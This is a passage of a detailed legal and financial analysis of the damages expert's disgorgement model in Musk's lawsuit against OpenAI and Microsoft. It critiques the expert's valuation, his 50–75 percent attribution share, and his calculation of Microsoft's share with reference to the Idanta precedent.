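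In February 2025, eight months before the recapitalization, a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets (Fortune, 2025). If Wazzan had used that price instead of $131 billion, his estimate would have been $48.7–73.1 billion. The bid is an imperfect check because the assets included control of the company, OpenAI's owners had not yet agreed on the nonprofit's percentage, and Musk may have had reasons for bidding other than the price. Fortune described the offer as a big obstacle to the restructuring Altman was trying to carry out.

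### Paper wealth and cash

Much of the nonprofit's $130 billion was a stake in the business, not cash available for grants, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out. The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes. The low end of Musk's claim against OpenAI alone was roughly 1,600 times that amount. 金融界 reported in December 2026 that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

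To pay $65.5 billion in cash, the nonprofit would have had to sell half its stake, or 13.1 percent of the whole company. OpenAI's largest funding round raised $122 billion, less than twice that amount. It took months to arrange, and most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Buyers who knew a court had forced the sale would probably have demanded a lower price. The $65.5 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of half the stake's value on paper, but probably overstates what the nonprofit could have raised by selling quickly. If the nonprofit had transferred shares instead, Musk would have borne the risk of a fall in their price.

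### Other people's money and work

An obvious objection to starting the calculation with $500 billion is that most of that value came from Microsoft and the thousands of people who have worked at OpenAI, not from the nonprofit's donors. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by October 2025, about 100 times the total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020.

The second step partly answers this, because Wazzan took only 26.2 percent of the company, leaving out the 27 percent held by Microsoft and the 47 percent held by employees and other investors. Musk's lawyers argued that Wazzan had accounted for employees by valuing the interest of the company's employee investment vehicle separately. OpenAI and Microsoft replied that employees had also added to the nonprofit's value before the for-profit existed. Wazzan had agreed with this at his deposition but had not calculated how much value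 they added.

Another difficulty is that an ownership percentage shows who is entitled to a company's value, not who created it. Suppose a charity owns a business worth $10 million, and an investor puts in $90 million for 90 percent of it. The charity's remaining 10 percent is still worth $10 million. If the business spends the money well and grows to $1 billion, the charity's share becomes $100 million. Counting only that share correctly leaves out the investor's $900 million, but the charity's $90 million gain also depended heavily on the investor's money and the employees' work.

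The nonprofit's $131 billion stake excludes Microsoft's shares but includes whatever value Microsoft's money and computing services added to the nonprofit's own shares. Wazzan could allow for that only in the third step, by crediting Musk with a smaller percentage. Musk could fairly reply that Microsoft would have had nothing to invest in without the early donors, but the same is true of the researchers who built the technology.

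OpenAI and Microsoft made a related objection about causation, writing that Wazzan "simply assumes" that every gain after the for-profit's creation was wrongful. That assumption is reasonable if creating the for-profit was the wrong, since the nonprofit would have had no such stake without the for-profit. It is much harder to defend if OpenAI was entitled to set up some kind of business and went wrong only later, or only in certain deals with Microsoft. A court would then have had to separate the gains due to the breach from those due to legitimate business, and Wazzan's first two steps provided no way to do so.

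The nonprofit's percentage was also negotiated. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits and gave up far too much for its new stake. If he is right, 26.2 percent understates what the nonprofit owned before October 2025. But under Wazzan's formula, the nonprofit would have owed Musk more if it had negotiated a larger stake. With 40 percent, it would have owed him at least $100 billion under the original notice, even though his gifts and the alleged wrong would have been the same.

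### The steps the defendants left for later

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude Wazzan's opinions three to six, which contain the attribution share and the amounts he calculated with it, but not the first two steps. Musk took this to mean that they accepted the overall framework. In their reply, they called that "baseless" and noted that they had already described the whole method as "made up" and "unverifiable". They reserved the right to challenge it later for lack of "fit", the requirement that expert testimony help to resolve the actual dispute. The first two steps were also harder to challenge, since OpenAI had itself announced that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion.

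## Attributing 50 to 75 percent of the value to Musk

Wazzan credited Musk with 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value. Each percentage point added $1.31 billion to the claim against OpenAI, about 34 times what Musk had given. Wazzan based the range on four factors, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed in its pretrial order. The table shows the factors and the percentages he used. The figures for the 2017 ownership table and xAI come from Briefly.

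| Factor | Figure |
|---|---|
| Musk's share of donations before he left in 2018 | roughly 60% |
| Musk's stake in a draft ownership table from 2017 | 51.2% |
| Musk's stake in xAI | 53% |
| Recruiting, contacts, advice and reputation | none |

The low estimate of 50 percent is just below all three percentages. The high estimate of 75 percent is 15 points above the largest, a difference worth $19.7 billion. Either those 15 points account for the help that Wazzan never quantified, or he allowed a wide margin.

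OpenAI and Microsoft objected that Wazzan had not explained why he chose these factors over others. Musk's lawyers answered that Wazzan had used "well-accepted finance principles" and that the defendants had not named any factor he should have added. In their reply brief, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that Wazzan had identified no such principles and that Musk had the burden of showing that the method was sound.

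### Donations before Musk left

Wazzan compared Musk's donations only with those that others made before February 2018, when Musk resigned from the board. He reasoned that this early money was "more important to OpenAI's success" than money that came in once the organization was "established".

Investors who back a startup in its first year run the greatest risk of losing everything, so they usually get more shares per dollar than later investors. But according to OpenAI and Microsoft, Wazzan cited no study, article or other evidence that early money had mattered more at OpenAI. When their lawyers asked him when the nonprofit had become established, he said this was "sort of a continuum". The 60 percent figure uses a cutoff instead, counting a gift from January 2018 in full and a gift from March 2018 not at all.

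The cutoff matters because other donors kept giving heavily after Musk had largely stopped. Donors gave $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020. If the 60 percent figure is right, about $63 million of that came before he left and about $70 million came later, almost none of it from him. Some of his $38 million may also fall after the cutoff, because he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. The dates should be easy to establish, since Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, describe a summary of about 60 donations that Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, said Musk had directed.

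If Wazzan had set the attribution share at 28.5 percent, Musk's share of donations from all five years, the claim against OpenAI would have been $37.4 billion, a little over half of the low estimate.

Treating all donations equally may be unfair to Musk if early money really did more for OpenAI. One way to allow for this is to count each early dollar as *k* later dollars:

*Musk's share = 38k ÷ (63.3k + 69.9)*

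Amounts are in millions of dollars. The formula assumes that Musk gave all $38 million before the cutoff, and the table uses the resulting donation share as his entire attribution share.

| Value of an early dollar | Musk's share of donations | Claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a later dollar | 28.5% | $37.4 billion |
| 2 later dollars | 38.7% | $50.7 billion |
| 5 later dollars | 49.2% | $64.4 billion |
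| 10 later dollars | 54.0% | $70.8 billion |
| Later dollars count for nothing | 60% | $78.6 billion |

Musk's share reaches 50 percent when an early dollar is worth about five and a half later ones. That ratio could be reasonable, since a successful startup's share price can rise that much in a few years. But the share cannot exceed 60 percent for any value of *k*, so donations alone cannot support the upper part of Wazzan's range.

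Musk's lawyers defended the donation figure as "inherently comparative", because a percentage of total giving already accounts for the other donors. They were right about this factor, but only for donors who gave before the cutoff.

### The 2017 ownership table

While discussing a for-profit company in 2017, the founders produced a pro forma cap table, a draft list of who would own how much of the company. Musk's stake was 51.2 percent. Wazzan considered the stakes in this table "particularly relevant", and Musk's lawyers argued that they showed how the co-founders viewed Musk's contributions.

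The table has an advantage over an expert's estimate because nobody drew it up to win a lawsuit, but the two sides disagreed about whose opinion it recorded. Musk's lawyers called it a proposal by Brockman and Sutskever, while Briefly reports that OpenAI treated the 51.2 percent as Musk's own bid for control. Brockman's private notes from that September give OpenAI's version some support. He wrote that "accepting Elon's terms" would make the other founders lose both their ability to choose and the economics, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous collection of notes on the court record. Trial exhibits described by The Verge also show that Brockman and Sutskever worried about how much control Musk would have. If they proposed the terms despite that worry, the terms are weak evidence of what they thought was fair.

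The founders never agreed on how to divide the shares, and Musk's lawyers did not dispute this. OpenAI and Microsoft said the lawyers also offered no evidence that Altman had accepted the table. Wazzan conceded at his deposition that each co-founder had a "different perspective" on Musk's relative contribution.

Musk described the talks differently at trial, testifying that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", as Bloomberg reported. He said Altman at first supported giving him a majority and then persuaded Brockman and Sutskever to oppose it, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Altman told the jury that Musk's demands for control had made him uncomfortable, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

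Even if all the founders had signed the table, the 51.2 percent would have been a poor measure of what Musk had already contributed. It was based on the assumption that he would invest $100 million in the new company and become much more involved in OpenAI, and he did neither. His lawyers replied that the table also included future investments by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI and Microsoft said this supported their argument, because the other three would have received smaller stakes for investing less. Musk's own testimony supports them. He told the jury, when explaining why he had wanted a majority, that he was "also providing the vast majority of the capital".

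If the $100 million alone would have bought the 51.2 percent, then $38 million at the same price would have bought about 19.5 percent, or $25.5 billion of the nonprofit's stake. This adjustment is crude and probably understates Musk's share, since the founders may also have been rewarding his past help and paying for his future work.

New investors would almost certainly have reduced Musk's majority, as he expected. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to him that they could build artificial general intelligence, their long-term goal, with less than $10 billion in hardware, according to emails OpenAI published. Musk's $100 million would have covered about 1 percent of $10 billion.

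OpenAI could therefore argue that 51.2 percent was only a starting stake. Musk has a good answer, which is that Wazzan applied his percentages only to the nonprofit's 26.2 percent of the company. Since 51.2 percent of that stake is 13.4 percent of the whole company, the calculation already allows for a good deal of dilution.

### The stake in xAI

Wazzan observed that Musk "tends to own a large share" of the companies he helps found and actively invests in, and listed Musk's stakes in five of them. His estimate used only the largest, a 53 percent stake in xAI. He took that figure from public reporting because he had no access to xAI's own figures.

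OpenAI and Microsoft called this "classic cherry-picking" and said that Wazzan had given no reason for leaving out Tesla. Musk's lawyers replied that founding an AI startup was more relevant than his role at an electric car maker. The distinction is sensible, but Wazzan did not make it himself. xAI is also an imperfect match for OpenAI, a charity that Musk founded with several others and left after a little over two years.

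Musk's lawyers also argued that his large stake in xAI reflected his "profound contributions" there. But at his deposition, Wazzan did not know how much Musk had invested in xAI, either in dollars or compared with others, and could not say whether Musk had an executive role. Without knowing the investment, Wazzan could not tell how much of the 53 percent stake Musk had earned through his work and how much he had bought. The figure was also out of date by the trial, because SpaceX had acquired xAI.

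A more basic objection is that Wazzan was supposed to value what Musk had contributed to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Even with better information about xAI, Musk's stake there would at most help to estimate how much of OpenAI he would have owned if the founders had set it up as a company in 2015. According to PYMNTS, Musk's filing said that he had been deprived of the upside he would have received, and his usual stake in startups is relevant to that complaint. But a missed return is a loss to Musk, and he had chosen a remedy based on the defendants' gains.

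### Recruiting, contacts, advice and reputation

Wazzan called Musk's nonfinancial help "very valuable" but never put a number on it. There is good evidence that Musk did help. His complaint cites his recruiting, his role as co-chairman and the time he gave, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan*. The Verge reported that trial exhibits confirm he largely drafted OpenAI's mission and had a strong influence on its early structure.

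The same exhibits contain evidence that other people helped. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave OpenAI a supercomputer in great demand, and Altman wanted to rely heavily on YC, the startup accelerator he then ran.

Recruiting was the most specific contribution Wazzan listed. He credited Musk with bringing in key people, including Sutskever and Durk Kingma, a machine-learning researcher, but at his deposition Wazzan did not know who Kingma was. He had not tried to value either man's work, and he could not say whether Sutskever's research or Musk's recruitment of him had been worth more to OpenAI. According to OpenAI and Microsoft, Wazzan also failed to consider whether anyone else had helped recruit the two men.

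A recruiter's share of the credit is hard to determine. Crediting Musk with everything Sutskever went on to do would leave Sutskever no credit for his own research, while crediting Musk only with the introduction might make his contribution worth no more than a headhunter's fee. Wazzan did not say where between these extremes he had placed Musk's contribution.

Musk also helped take people away from OpenAI. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, brought out at trial that Musk had helped recruit OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla. Savitt also showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Musk answered that people should be free to work where they want, according to Bloomberg. That may justify his conduct, but a full account of his contribution would still have to subtract the value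 of the people OpenAI lost.

Musk's lawyers pointed out that the defendants' experts had not proposed a way to measure nonfinancial help either. OpenAI and Microsoft said this was not their experts' job. Musk's lawyers had a fair practical point, since leaving out help because nobody can measure it would value it at zero, which is certainly wrong. But it would also be wrong to leave out what Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the staff contributed because nobody can measure it.

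### Combining the factors

Wazzan did not say how much weight he gave to each factor or how he got from them to a range. When OpenAI's lawyers asked how much of the 50 to 75 percent came from Musk's donations, he said all of it. They asked whether that meant none of it came from Musk's other help. "All of it is attributed to all of it," Wazzan answered. "I haven't parsed it out." Later in the deposition, he said he had taken everything "as a whole", and that working out how much came from nonfinancial help would be a "different analysis" that he could not do reliably "on the fly".

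OpenAI and Microsoft called the result a black box. Wazzan had described no calculation that led from the four facts to 50 to 75 percent, so another economist could not have reproduced the range or tested whether it was right.

Musk's lawyers replied that Wazzan had analyzed each factor in detail and that the factors, though distinct, were "mutually reinforcing". The three estimates of Musk's role all fall between 51 and 60 percent, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The ownership table and the xAI stake both depended partly on money, and both probably reflected Musk's reputation and ability to recruit, which Wazzan then counted again as a separate factor. The agreement also depends on Wazzan's choices, since a different cutoff for donations or a different comparison company would have spread the figures much further apart.

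A simple average gives some idea of how much each choice matters. The average of 60, 51.2 and 53 percent is 54.7 percent, which would make the claim against OpenAI $71.7 billion. Replacing Musk's 60 percent share of early donations with his 28.5 percent share of all donations would lower the average to 44.2 percent and the claim to $58.0 billion. If the donation share were used alone, without the ownership table and xAI, the same change would lower the claim from $78.6 billion to $37.4 billion.

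Under this method, the two most ridiculed stakes lower Musk's claim if the early cutoff stands and raise it only if the cutoff is rejected. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore had more to gain from attacking the cutoff than from attacking xAI.

Musk's lawyers asked the judge to let Wazzan testify about Musk's contributions even if she rejected both stakes. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that Wazzan's method depended on all four factors, so removing two would only make it worse.

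Because Wazzan did not separate money from other help, it is also hard to see what he was assuming about everyone else. Any attribution share that combines the two has to satisfy this equation:

*attribution share = (weight of money × Musk's share of the money) + (weight of other help × Musk's share of the other help)*

The two weights add up to 100 percent. "Other help" means everything of value that people gave the nonprofit apart from money, including the founders' work and the staff's research. The table shows the share of that help Wazzan would have had to credit to Musk to arrive at his range.

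| Weight of money | Musk's share of the money | Share of other help needed for 50% | Share of other help needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% (early donations) | 47% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% (early donations) | 40% | 90% |
| 75% | 60% (early donations) | 20% | more than 100% |
| 25% | 28.5% (all donations) | 57% | 90% |
| 50% | 28.5% (all donations) | 71% | more than 100% |
| 75% | 28.5% (all donations) | more than 100% | more than 100% |

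The high estimate is very hard to defend. Even with the early cutoff, if money and nonfinancial contributions counted equally, Musk would have had to provide 90 percent of the nonfinancial contributions, leaving 10 percent for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the researchers combined. The low estimate is more plausible with the early cutoff, particularly if money mattered most in those years. With all donations included, the low estimate would require Musk to have provided more than half of the nonfinancial contributions at any of these weights.

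### Credit for everyone else

Wazzan wrote in his report that it was "necessary" to compare Musk's contributions with those of others. Yet neither of his two reports gives a percentage for anyone but Musk. He testified that he had not worked out the contributions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees, and he could not name everyone who had added to the nonprofit's value. He said he didn't "need to know all the other people", and that "the other guys would reside in the piece that's left over" after Musk's share.

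Wazzan's range leaves 25 to 50 percent of the nonprofit's stake, worth $32.8 billion to $65.5 billion, for people other than Musk. OpenAI therefore exaggerated when it claimed, according to Briefly, that the range implied the scientists and programmers who invented ChatGPT had contributed nothing to the nonprofit's value.

Still, he could find everyone else's share by subtraction only if he had measured Musk's accurately. He had a reasonable measure of Musk's donations, but not of anything else. Musk's lawyers insisted that he had carried out a comparative analysis, and Gonzalez Rogers later agreed when she allowed his testimony, but the percentages he compared were only for money.

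Jurors also could not have divided the estimate among Musk's own contributions. If they had decided that OpenAI misused his cash but not his free rent, or that only some of his gifts came with conditions, they would have had no way to tell how much of the 50 to 75 percent to subtract. According to OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk conceded that Wazzan had provided no framework for this, but said there was ample evidence about his contributions for the jury to use. Jurors could have learned from that evidence what Musk gave and when, but not how much more Wazzan valued an early gift than a later one.

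Wazzan defended his approach by testifying that the facts were "pretty unique" and that this step of his method would not appear in a textbook. He had never used the calculation before, and Musk's lawyers had first contacted his consulting firm only three months before he submitted his opinions. The unusual facts justify some improvisation, since few charities have come to own a stake worth $131 billion. But Musk also argues that Wazzan used well-accepted principles, which is awkward if no textbook covers the problem.

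Economics has a textbook method for dividing credit for joint work, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each member of a group the average value they would add by joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a four-person project is worth nothing if anyone is missing. The last person to join adds the whole value, and each person is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each receives 25 percent.

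Musk told the jury that OpenAI would not exist without him. If that is true, and also true of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever but of nobody else, the method would give him 25 percent of the nonprofit's stake, or $32.8 billion. Each further indispensable person would reduce his share. Being indispensable therefore does not by itself entitle anyone to a majority. The method would not have settled the dispute, because it requires knowing what OpenAI would have been worth without each contributor, which nobody can observe.

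### Objections to any attribution share

Wazzan could have avoided many of these objections by justifying his cutoff date or showing the result for several dates, leaving out the ownership table and xAI, stating his weights, and estimating a share for each main contributor. His estimate would still have been imprecise, but disgorgement requires only a reasonable approximation.

Other objections would apply no matter how carefully an expert worked. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that nobody had expected Musk to be compensated for his contributions. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money generally have no recourse except to stop giving, unless someone lied to them to get the gift. If that general rule applied to Musk, he would be owed nothing, even if he had created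 90 percent of OpenAI's value. Musk answers that disgorgement depends on the defendants' conduct, but that does not explain why his share of the contributions should determine the amount.

Any estimate based on Musk's early contributions has to assume that their importance stayed the same as OpenAI grew. Even if he was responsible for 60 percent of what the nonprofit had become by 2018, he may not have been responsible for 60 percent of what it gained by later breaking its promises.

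Musk's nonfinancial help is also hard to count under the charitable trust claim, because a trust holds property, and OpenAI could not hold advice, introductions or a reputation in trust as it could a donation. Fraud would have been a better basis, because Musk could have argued that the founders deceived him into giving his time as well as his money, but he dropped the fraud claims before the trial. Unjust enrichment might still have covered his services, but for breach of trust the natural starting point was his share of the donations, which was 60 percent at most and 28.5 percent if every dollar counted equally.

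## Bringing in Microsoft and calculating its part

Wazzan also used the 50 to 75 percent to calculate what Microsoft owed, although Musk had never given Microsoft anything. The claim against Microsoft therefore had to depend on how it had helped OpenAI. In his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk alleged that OpenAI was "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft" and that Microsoft was directing the change with Altman and Brockman. He later argued that each of Microsoft's investments had helped OpenAI breach its duties to him.

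### The claim that survived

Musk brought three claims against Microsoft for the first trial: interference with a contract, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) dismissed the first two. The interference claim required a contract between Musk and OpenAI, and his lawyers conceded that it failed along with the implied contract claim, which he had already dropped.

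The unjust enrichment claim failed because Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had neither alleged nor offered evidence of any direct benefit to Microsoft. A standalone unjust enrichment claim works like an implied agreement to pay for a benefit, so the defendant must have obtained the benefit from the plaintiff. Musk's donations had gone to OpenAI. His lawyers also admitted that the claim relied on the same evidence as the aiding and abetting claim and sought the same relief.

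Musk lost unjust enrichment as a separate claim, but Gonzalez Rogers allowed him to pursue it as a remedy for aiding and abetting, a distinction that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) also pointed out. He could still ask for all of the $13.30–25.06 billion, but only if he won on aiding and abetting.

Microsoft also tried to use the dismissal against Wazzan's figures. In their February reply brief, OpenAI and Microsoft argued that the figures depended on Microsoft's "unauthorized commercial use" of Musk's donations, which they said was irrelevant to aiding and abetting and would confuse the jury. The objection has some merit, because Wazzan tried to trace part of Microsoft's profit to Musk's gifts, and the judge had just found that Microsoft received no direct benefit from Musk.

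The remaining claim concerned the fiduciary duty OpenAI would have owed Musk under a charitable trust, so by the trial the parties were calling the claim aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. Microsoft could be liable on this claim only if OpenAI had breached such a trust.

### What Microsoft knew

Under California law, a company aids and abets a breach of duty if it knows that someone else's conduct is a breach and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The company does not need to owe the victim a duty itself. It must actually know of the specific wrong, and a "hunch that something fishy was going on" is not enough. But a plaintiff can prove knowledge indirectly, with evidence that the company must have known.

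When Microsoft asked for summary judgment, it contested only the knowledge requirement. It would have had trouble denying that it gave OpenAI substantial help, having invested billions and built supercomputers for training OpenAI's models. Musk's evidence of knowledge came mostly from Microsoft's own files:

- In August 2016, an internal presentation described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair.
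- In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".
- In October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed their wish to avoid being drawn into something, according to notes from the meeting. The reason given was that Microsoft was "effectively owning" another organization, presumably OpenAI. The notes also record Satya Nadella, the chief executive, saying that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".
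- In February 2022, Altman shared plans to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control and so reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity will break tax rules by enriching private parties.

Gonzalez Rogers called this "considerable evidence" and left the jury to decide whether Microsoft had known of a breach.

Scott's email is probably the most damaging item, because it shows he was thinking about the donors 16 months before Microsoft's first investment. But he was guessing at their wishes. Musk had to show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaching a duty, and a charity can disappoint its donors without breaching a duty. The 2020 notes mention Musk by name, but they date from after the first investment. They also came a month after Musk publicly complained that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Executives might well discuss such a complaint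 without believing he had a legal case. The complaint also weakened Musk's case on timing, since he made it almost four years before suing OpenAI in federal court.

Microsoft replied that nobody had told it about any duty to Musk. In agreements signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023, OpenAI had promised that the deals would not violate its obligations to anyone else. Such promises are routine in investment contracts, so they are only modest evidence of what Microsoft's executives believed, but they are consistent with Microsoft's account. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption also disclosed no agreement with Musk. Gonzalez Rogers decided that this evidence contradicted Musk's but did not negate it.

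A Microsoft lawyer said there was no evidence that the company had "aided and abetted" OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Microsoft tried to "lie low" at trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), and its lawyers occasionally reminded jurors that much of the quarrel had happened before the company became involved. Nadella testified for two and a half hours, much of it about November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then reinstated him a few days later, after Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. The episode supports Musk's account of a charity that could no longer act against its largest investor, but by then Microsoft had already agreed to nearly all of its investments.

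Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the defense had built its trial strategy "completely" around what the jury had to find, including actual knowledge and substantial assistance. His firm, Dechert (2026), lists Musk's tweets among the material it relied on at trial.

### Working back to Microsoft's gain

Wazzan calculated Microsoft's part by applying the percentages he had used for OpenAI to Microsoft's gain:

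*Microsoft's wrongful gains = Microsoft's gain × nonprofit's share × attribution share*

Assuming that the nonprofit's share was 26.2 percent throughout, dividing the amounts in Musk's notice by these percentages gives the gain he must have started with. For comparison, the last row shows the $135 billion value of Microsoft's 27 percent stake in a $500 billion company, minus the $13.75 billion it had invested ($1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021, $10 billion in 2023 and $750 million in 2024).

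| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the notice | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Nonprofit's share | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Attribution share | 50% | 75% |
| Implied gain | $101.5 billion | $127.5 billion |
| Microsoft's stake less its investments | $121.3 billion | $121.3 billion |

The low figure is about $20 billion less than Microsoft's apparent profit on its shares, and the high figure is about $6 billion more. The high figure is less certain because the high end of the claim against OpenAI also includes an unexplained increase. Wazzan might have assumed a higher company valuation or a larger share for the nonprofit, and each would imply a different gain for Microsoft.

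One way around this is to divide Microsoft's amount by OpenAI's. If Wazzan used the same nonprofit share and attribution share for both companies, these cancel out and leave Microsoft's gain as a fraction of the for-profit's value:

- Low end: $13.30 billion ÷ $65.50 billion = 20.3%
- High end: $25.06 billion ÷ $109.43 billion = 22.9%

Microsoft's stake minus its investments is about 24.3 percent of $500 billion. On this reading, Wazzan put Microsoft's gain below that percentage at both ends of his range. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion throughout, the high-end gain was $114.5 billion. It was $127.5 billion only if he used a valuation of about $557 billion.

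The real inputs to the Microsoft calculation are hard to find. In her March ruling, Gonzalez Rogers cited the paragraphs of Wazzan's report that explain the calculation but gave none of their dollar amounts. Microsoft also wanted to redact competitively sensitive information from his deposition, and she put off deciding whether to allow it.

Some published figures add up to the low-end gain of $101.5 billion. Under its old agreements, Microsoft could collect up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion on its first three investments, or $92 billion in total. GeekWire reports testimony that Microsoft had also earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. But the gap between $101.5 billion and $114.5 billion is $13 billion, close to what Microsoft had invested, so Wazzan may have subtracted the investments only at the low end. The two explanations conflict,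 because the first does not subtract the investments at all, so at least one of the matches must be a coincidence. Both may be, since there are so many figures to combine.

### The second use of 26.2 percent

In the calculation for OpenAI, multiplying by 26.2 percent turns the value of the whole company into the value of the nonprofit's stake. Microsoft's gain, however, is already that of a single shareholder. OpenAI and Microsoft complained that Wazzan had multiplied Microsoft's gain by 26.2 percent anyway and had never given a reason. Musk's lawyers answered that he had explained it in his report and at his deposition.

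*Briefly* describes Wazzan as calculating how much of Microsoft's profits went back into funding the nonprofit. The defendants similarly said he had assumed that Microsoft's stake should flow back to the nonprofit. He may have reasoned that if Microsoft returned its gain to the for-profit, the nonprofit would benefit in proportion to its 26.2 percent stake.

That reasoning would produce a different percentage. If Microsoft gave its shares back and the for-profit canceled them, 73 percent of the original shares would remain, and the nonprofit's stake would rise from 26.2 to 35.9 percent. The nonprofit would then receive 35.9 percent of the returned value, which would raise the low end of the claim against Microsoft from $13.3 billion to $18.2 billion. If Microsoft instead gave its gain directly to the nonprofit, the nonprofit would receive all of it, so there would be no reason to multiply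 by any ownership share.

Without the second multiplication by 26.2 percent, the claim against Microsoft would have been $50.8–95.6 billion. The step that Microsoft attacked as unexplained had cut the amount it might owe by almost three-quarters. Microsoft gained from the objection only if the judge threw the calculation out, because the claim could have become much larger if she had told Wazzan to correct it.

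The small percentages are also hard to reconcile with disgorgement. Multiplying 26.2 percent by 50 to 75 percent gives 13.1 to 19.7 percent, so Microsoft would have kept more than 80 percent of its gain. Wazzan could have defended the low percentages as a rough allowance for what Microsoft had earned legitimately with its own money and computing, but he did not compare the legitimate and wrongful parts of the profit, as that defense would have required.

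His 50 to 75 percent also came from comparing Musk with other people who had helped the nonprofit, and the donation figure stopped in February 2018, before Microsoft invested. The range did not measure Musk's role in the profit Microsoft made on $13.75 billion of its own money, even if it fairly measured his role in the nonprofit.

### Double counting

Musk's lawyers had written that Wazzan's three steps estimated the amount "that OpenAI and Microsoft wrongfully gained" from OpenAI's commercial operations. OpenAI and Microsoft cited this sentence and argued that if the three steps already covered both companies' gains, anything Musk added for Microsoft counted the same gains twice.

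Suppose two people commit a fraud together and each makes $100. A court can take $100 from each without counting anything twice. But if the victim's expert testified that the two made $100 in total, the victim can't use that testimony to collect $200. Musk's lawyers had described the calculation in a way that resembled the second case. The shares resemble the first, because the nonprofit and Microsoft own different parts of the for-profit, and the nonprofit's $131 billion doesn't include the value of Microsoft's 27 percent.

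The overlap is greater if Wazzan meant, as the defendants said, that Microsoft's gain should return to the nonprofit. Musk would then be claiming half or more of the nonprofit's wealth and the same share of whatever it could recover from Microsoft. Those are still separate assets, but they would no longer be separate gains by two wrongdoers, because the nonprofit would be the victim of Microsoft's conduct while also owing Musk money as a wrongdoer. Wazzan's method had no way to resolve this conflict.

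### Musk's reply on secondary liability

The defendants' broadest objection was that the calculation did not depend on what Microsoft itself had done. At his deposition, Wazzan said it was "not necessary" to analyze how Microsoft's conduct had led to its gains, because he had assumed it was liable. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that neither the nonprofit's ownership share nor Musk's part in building the nonprofit was relevant to how much Microsoft had gained by aiding a breach.

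Musk's lawyers replied that aiding and abetting is a form of secondary liability, which makes a helper responsible for someone else's wrong. They argued that if OpenAI's breach produced Microsoft's profits, Wazzan did not have to work out which of those profits came from Microsoft's help.

This reply works better for losses than for profits. A driver who knowingly helps with a $1 million robbery can owe the victim the full $1 million, even if he only drove. But to take away the driver's own profit, a court has to separate what he was paid for the robbery from his ordinary wages. Similarly, secondary liability could explain why Microsoft would be liable for OpenAI's breach, but not how much of Microsoft's $135 billion stake came from the breach and how much from lawful business with a promising company.

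### The Idanta precedent

Both sides relied on the same California appeal ruling, *American Master Lease LLC v. Idanta Partners, Ltd* (Segal, 2014). The case involved a small company, American Master Lease (AML), with a method for helping property owners defer tax by swapping their buildings for interests in larger properties. Neal Roberts and his family owned most of AML, and three other members ran its operations. David Dunn, who headed the venture capital firm Idanta, proposed a new company in which Idanta would own 80 percent and AML 5 percent, but Roberts refused.

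The managers went ahead without him. In March 2004 one of them incorporated a company called FPI. The next month Idanta and Dunn's family trust bought 85 percent of it for $2.3 million, and the managers granted FPI a license to use AML's method. Dunn knew that their authority to grant it was questionable. A jury found that he and the other investors had known the managers would breach their duties to AML and had given them substantial assistance.

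The investors argued on appeal that they owed AML no duty, that AML could not demand their profits, and that in any case they could not owe more than the managers had gained. They lost on all three points. Segal wrote that the investors were independent wrongdoers who had to give up their own net gain. This helped Musk a great deal, because Microsoft could not limit its liability to what Altman and Brockman had made.

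But the investors won a new trial on the amount. They had agreed to sell their shares back to FPI for $5.8 million but received only $3.3 million. The jury awarded AML $7.1 million, the full $5.8 million plus interest. The jury instructions had wrongly kept jurors from crediting the investors with the $2.3 million they paid for the shares or considering that the investors never collected the full price. Segal put their net benefit at about $1 million, a seventh of the award.

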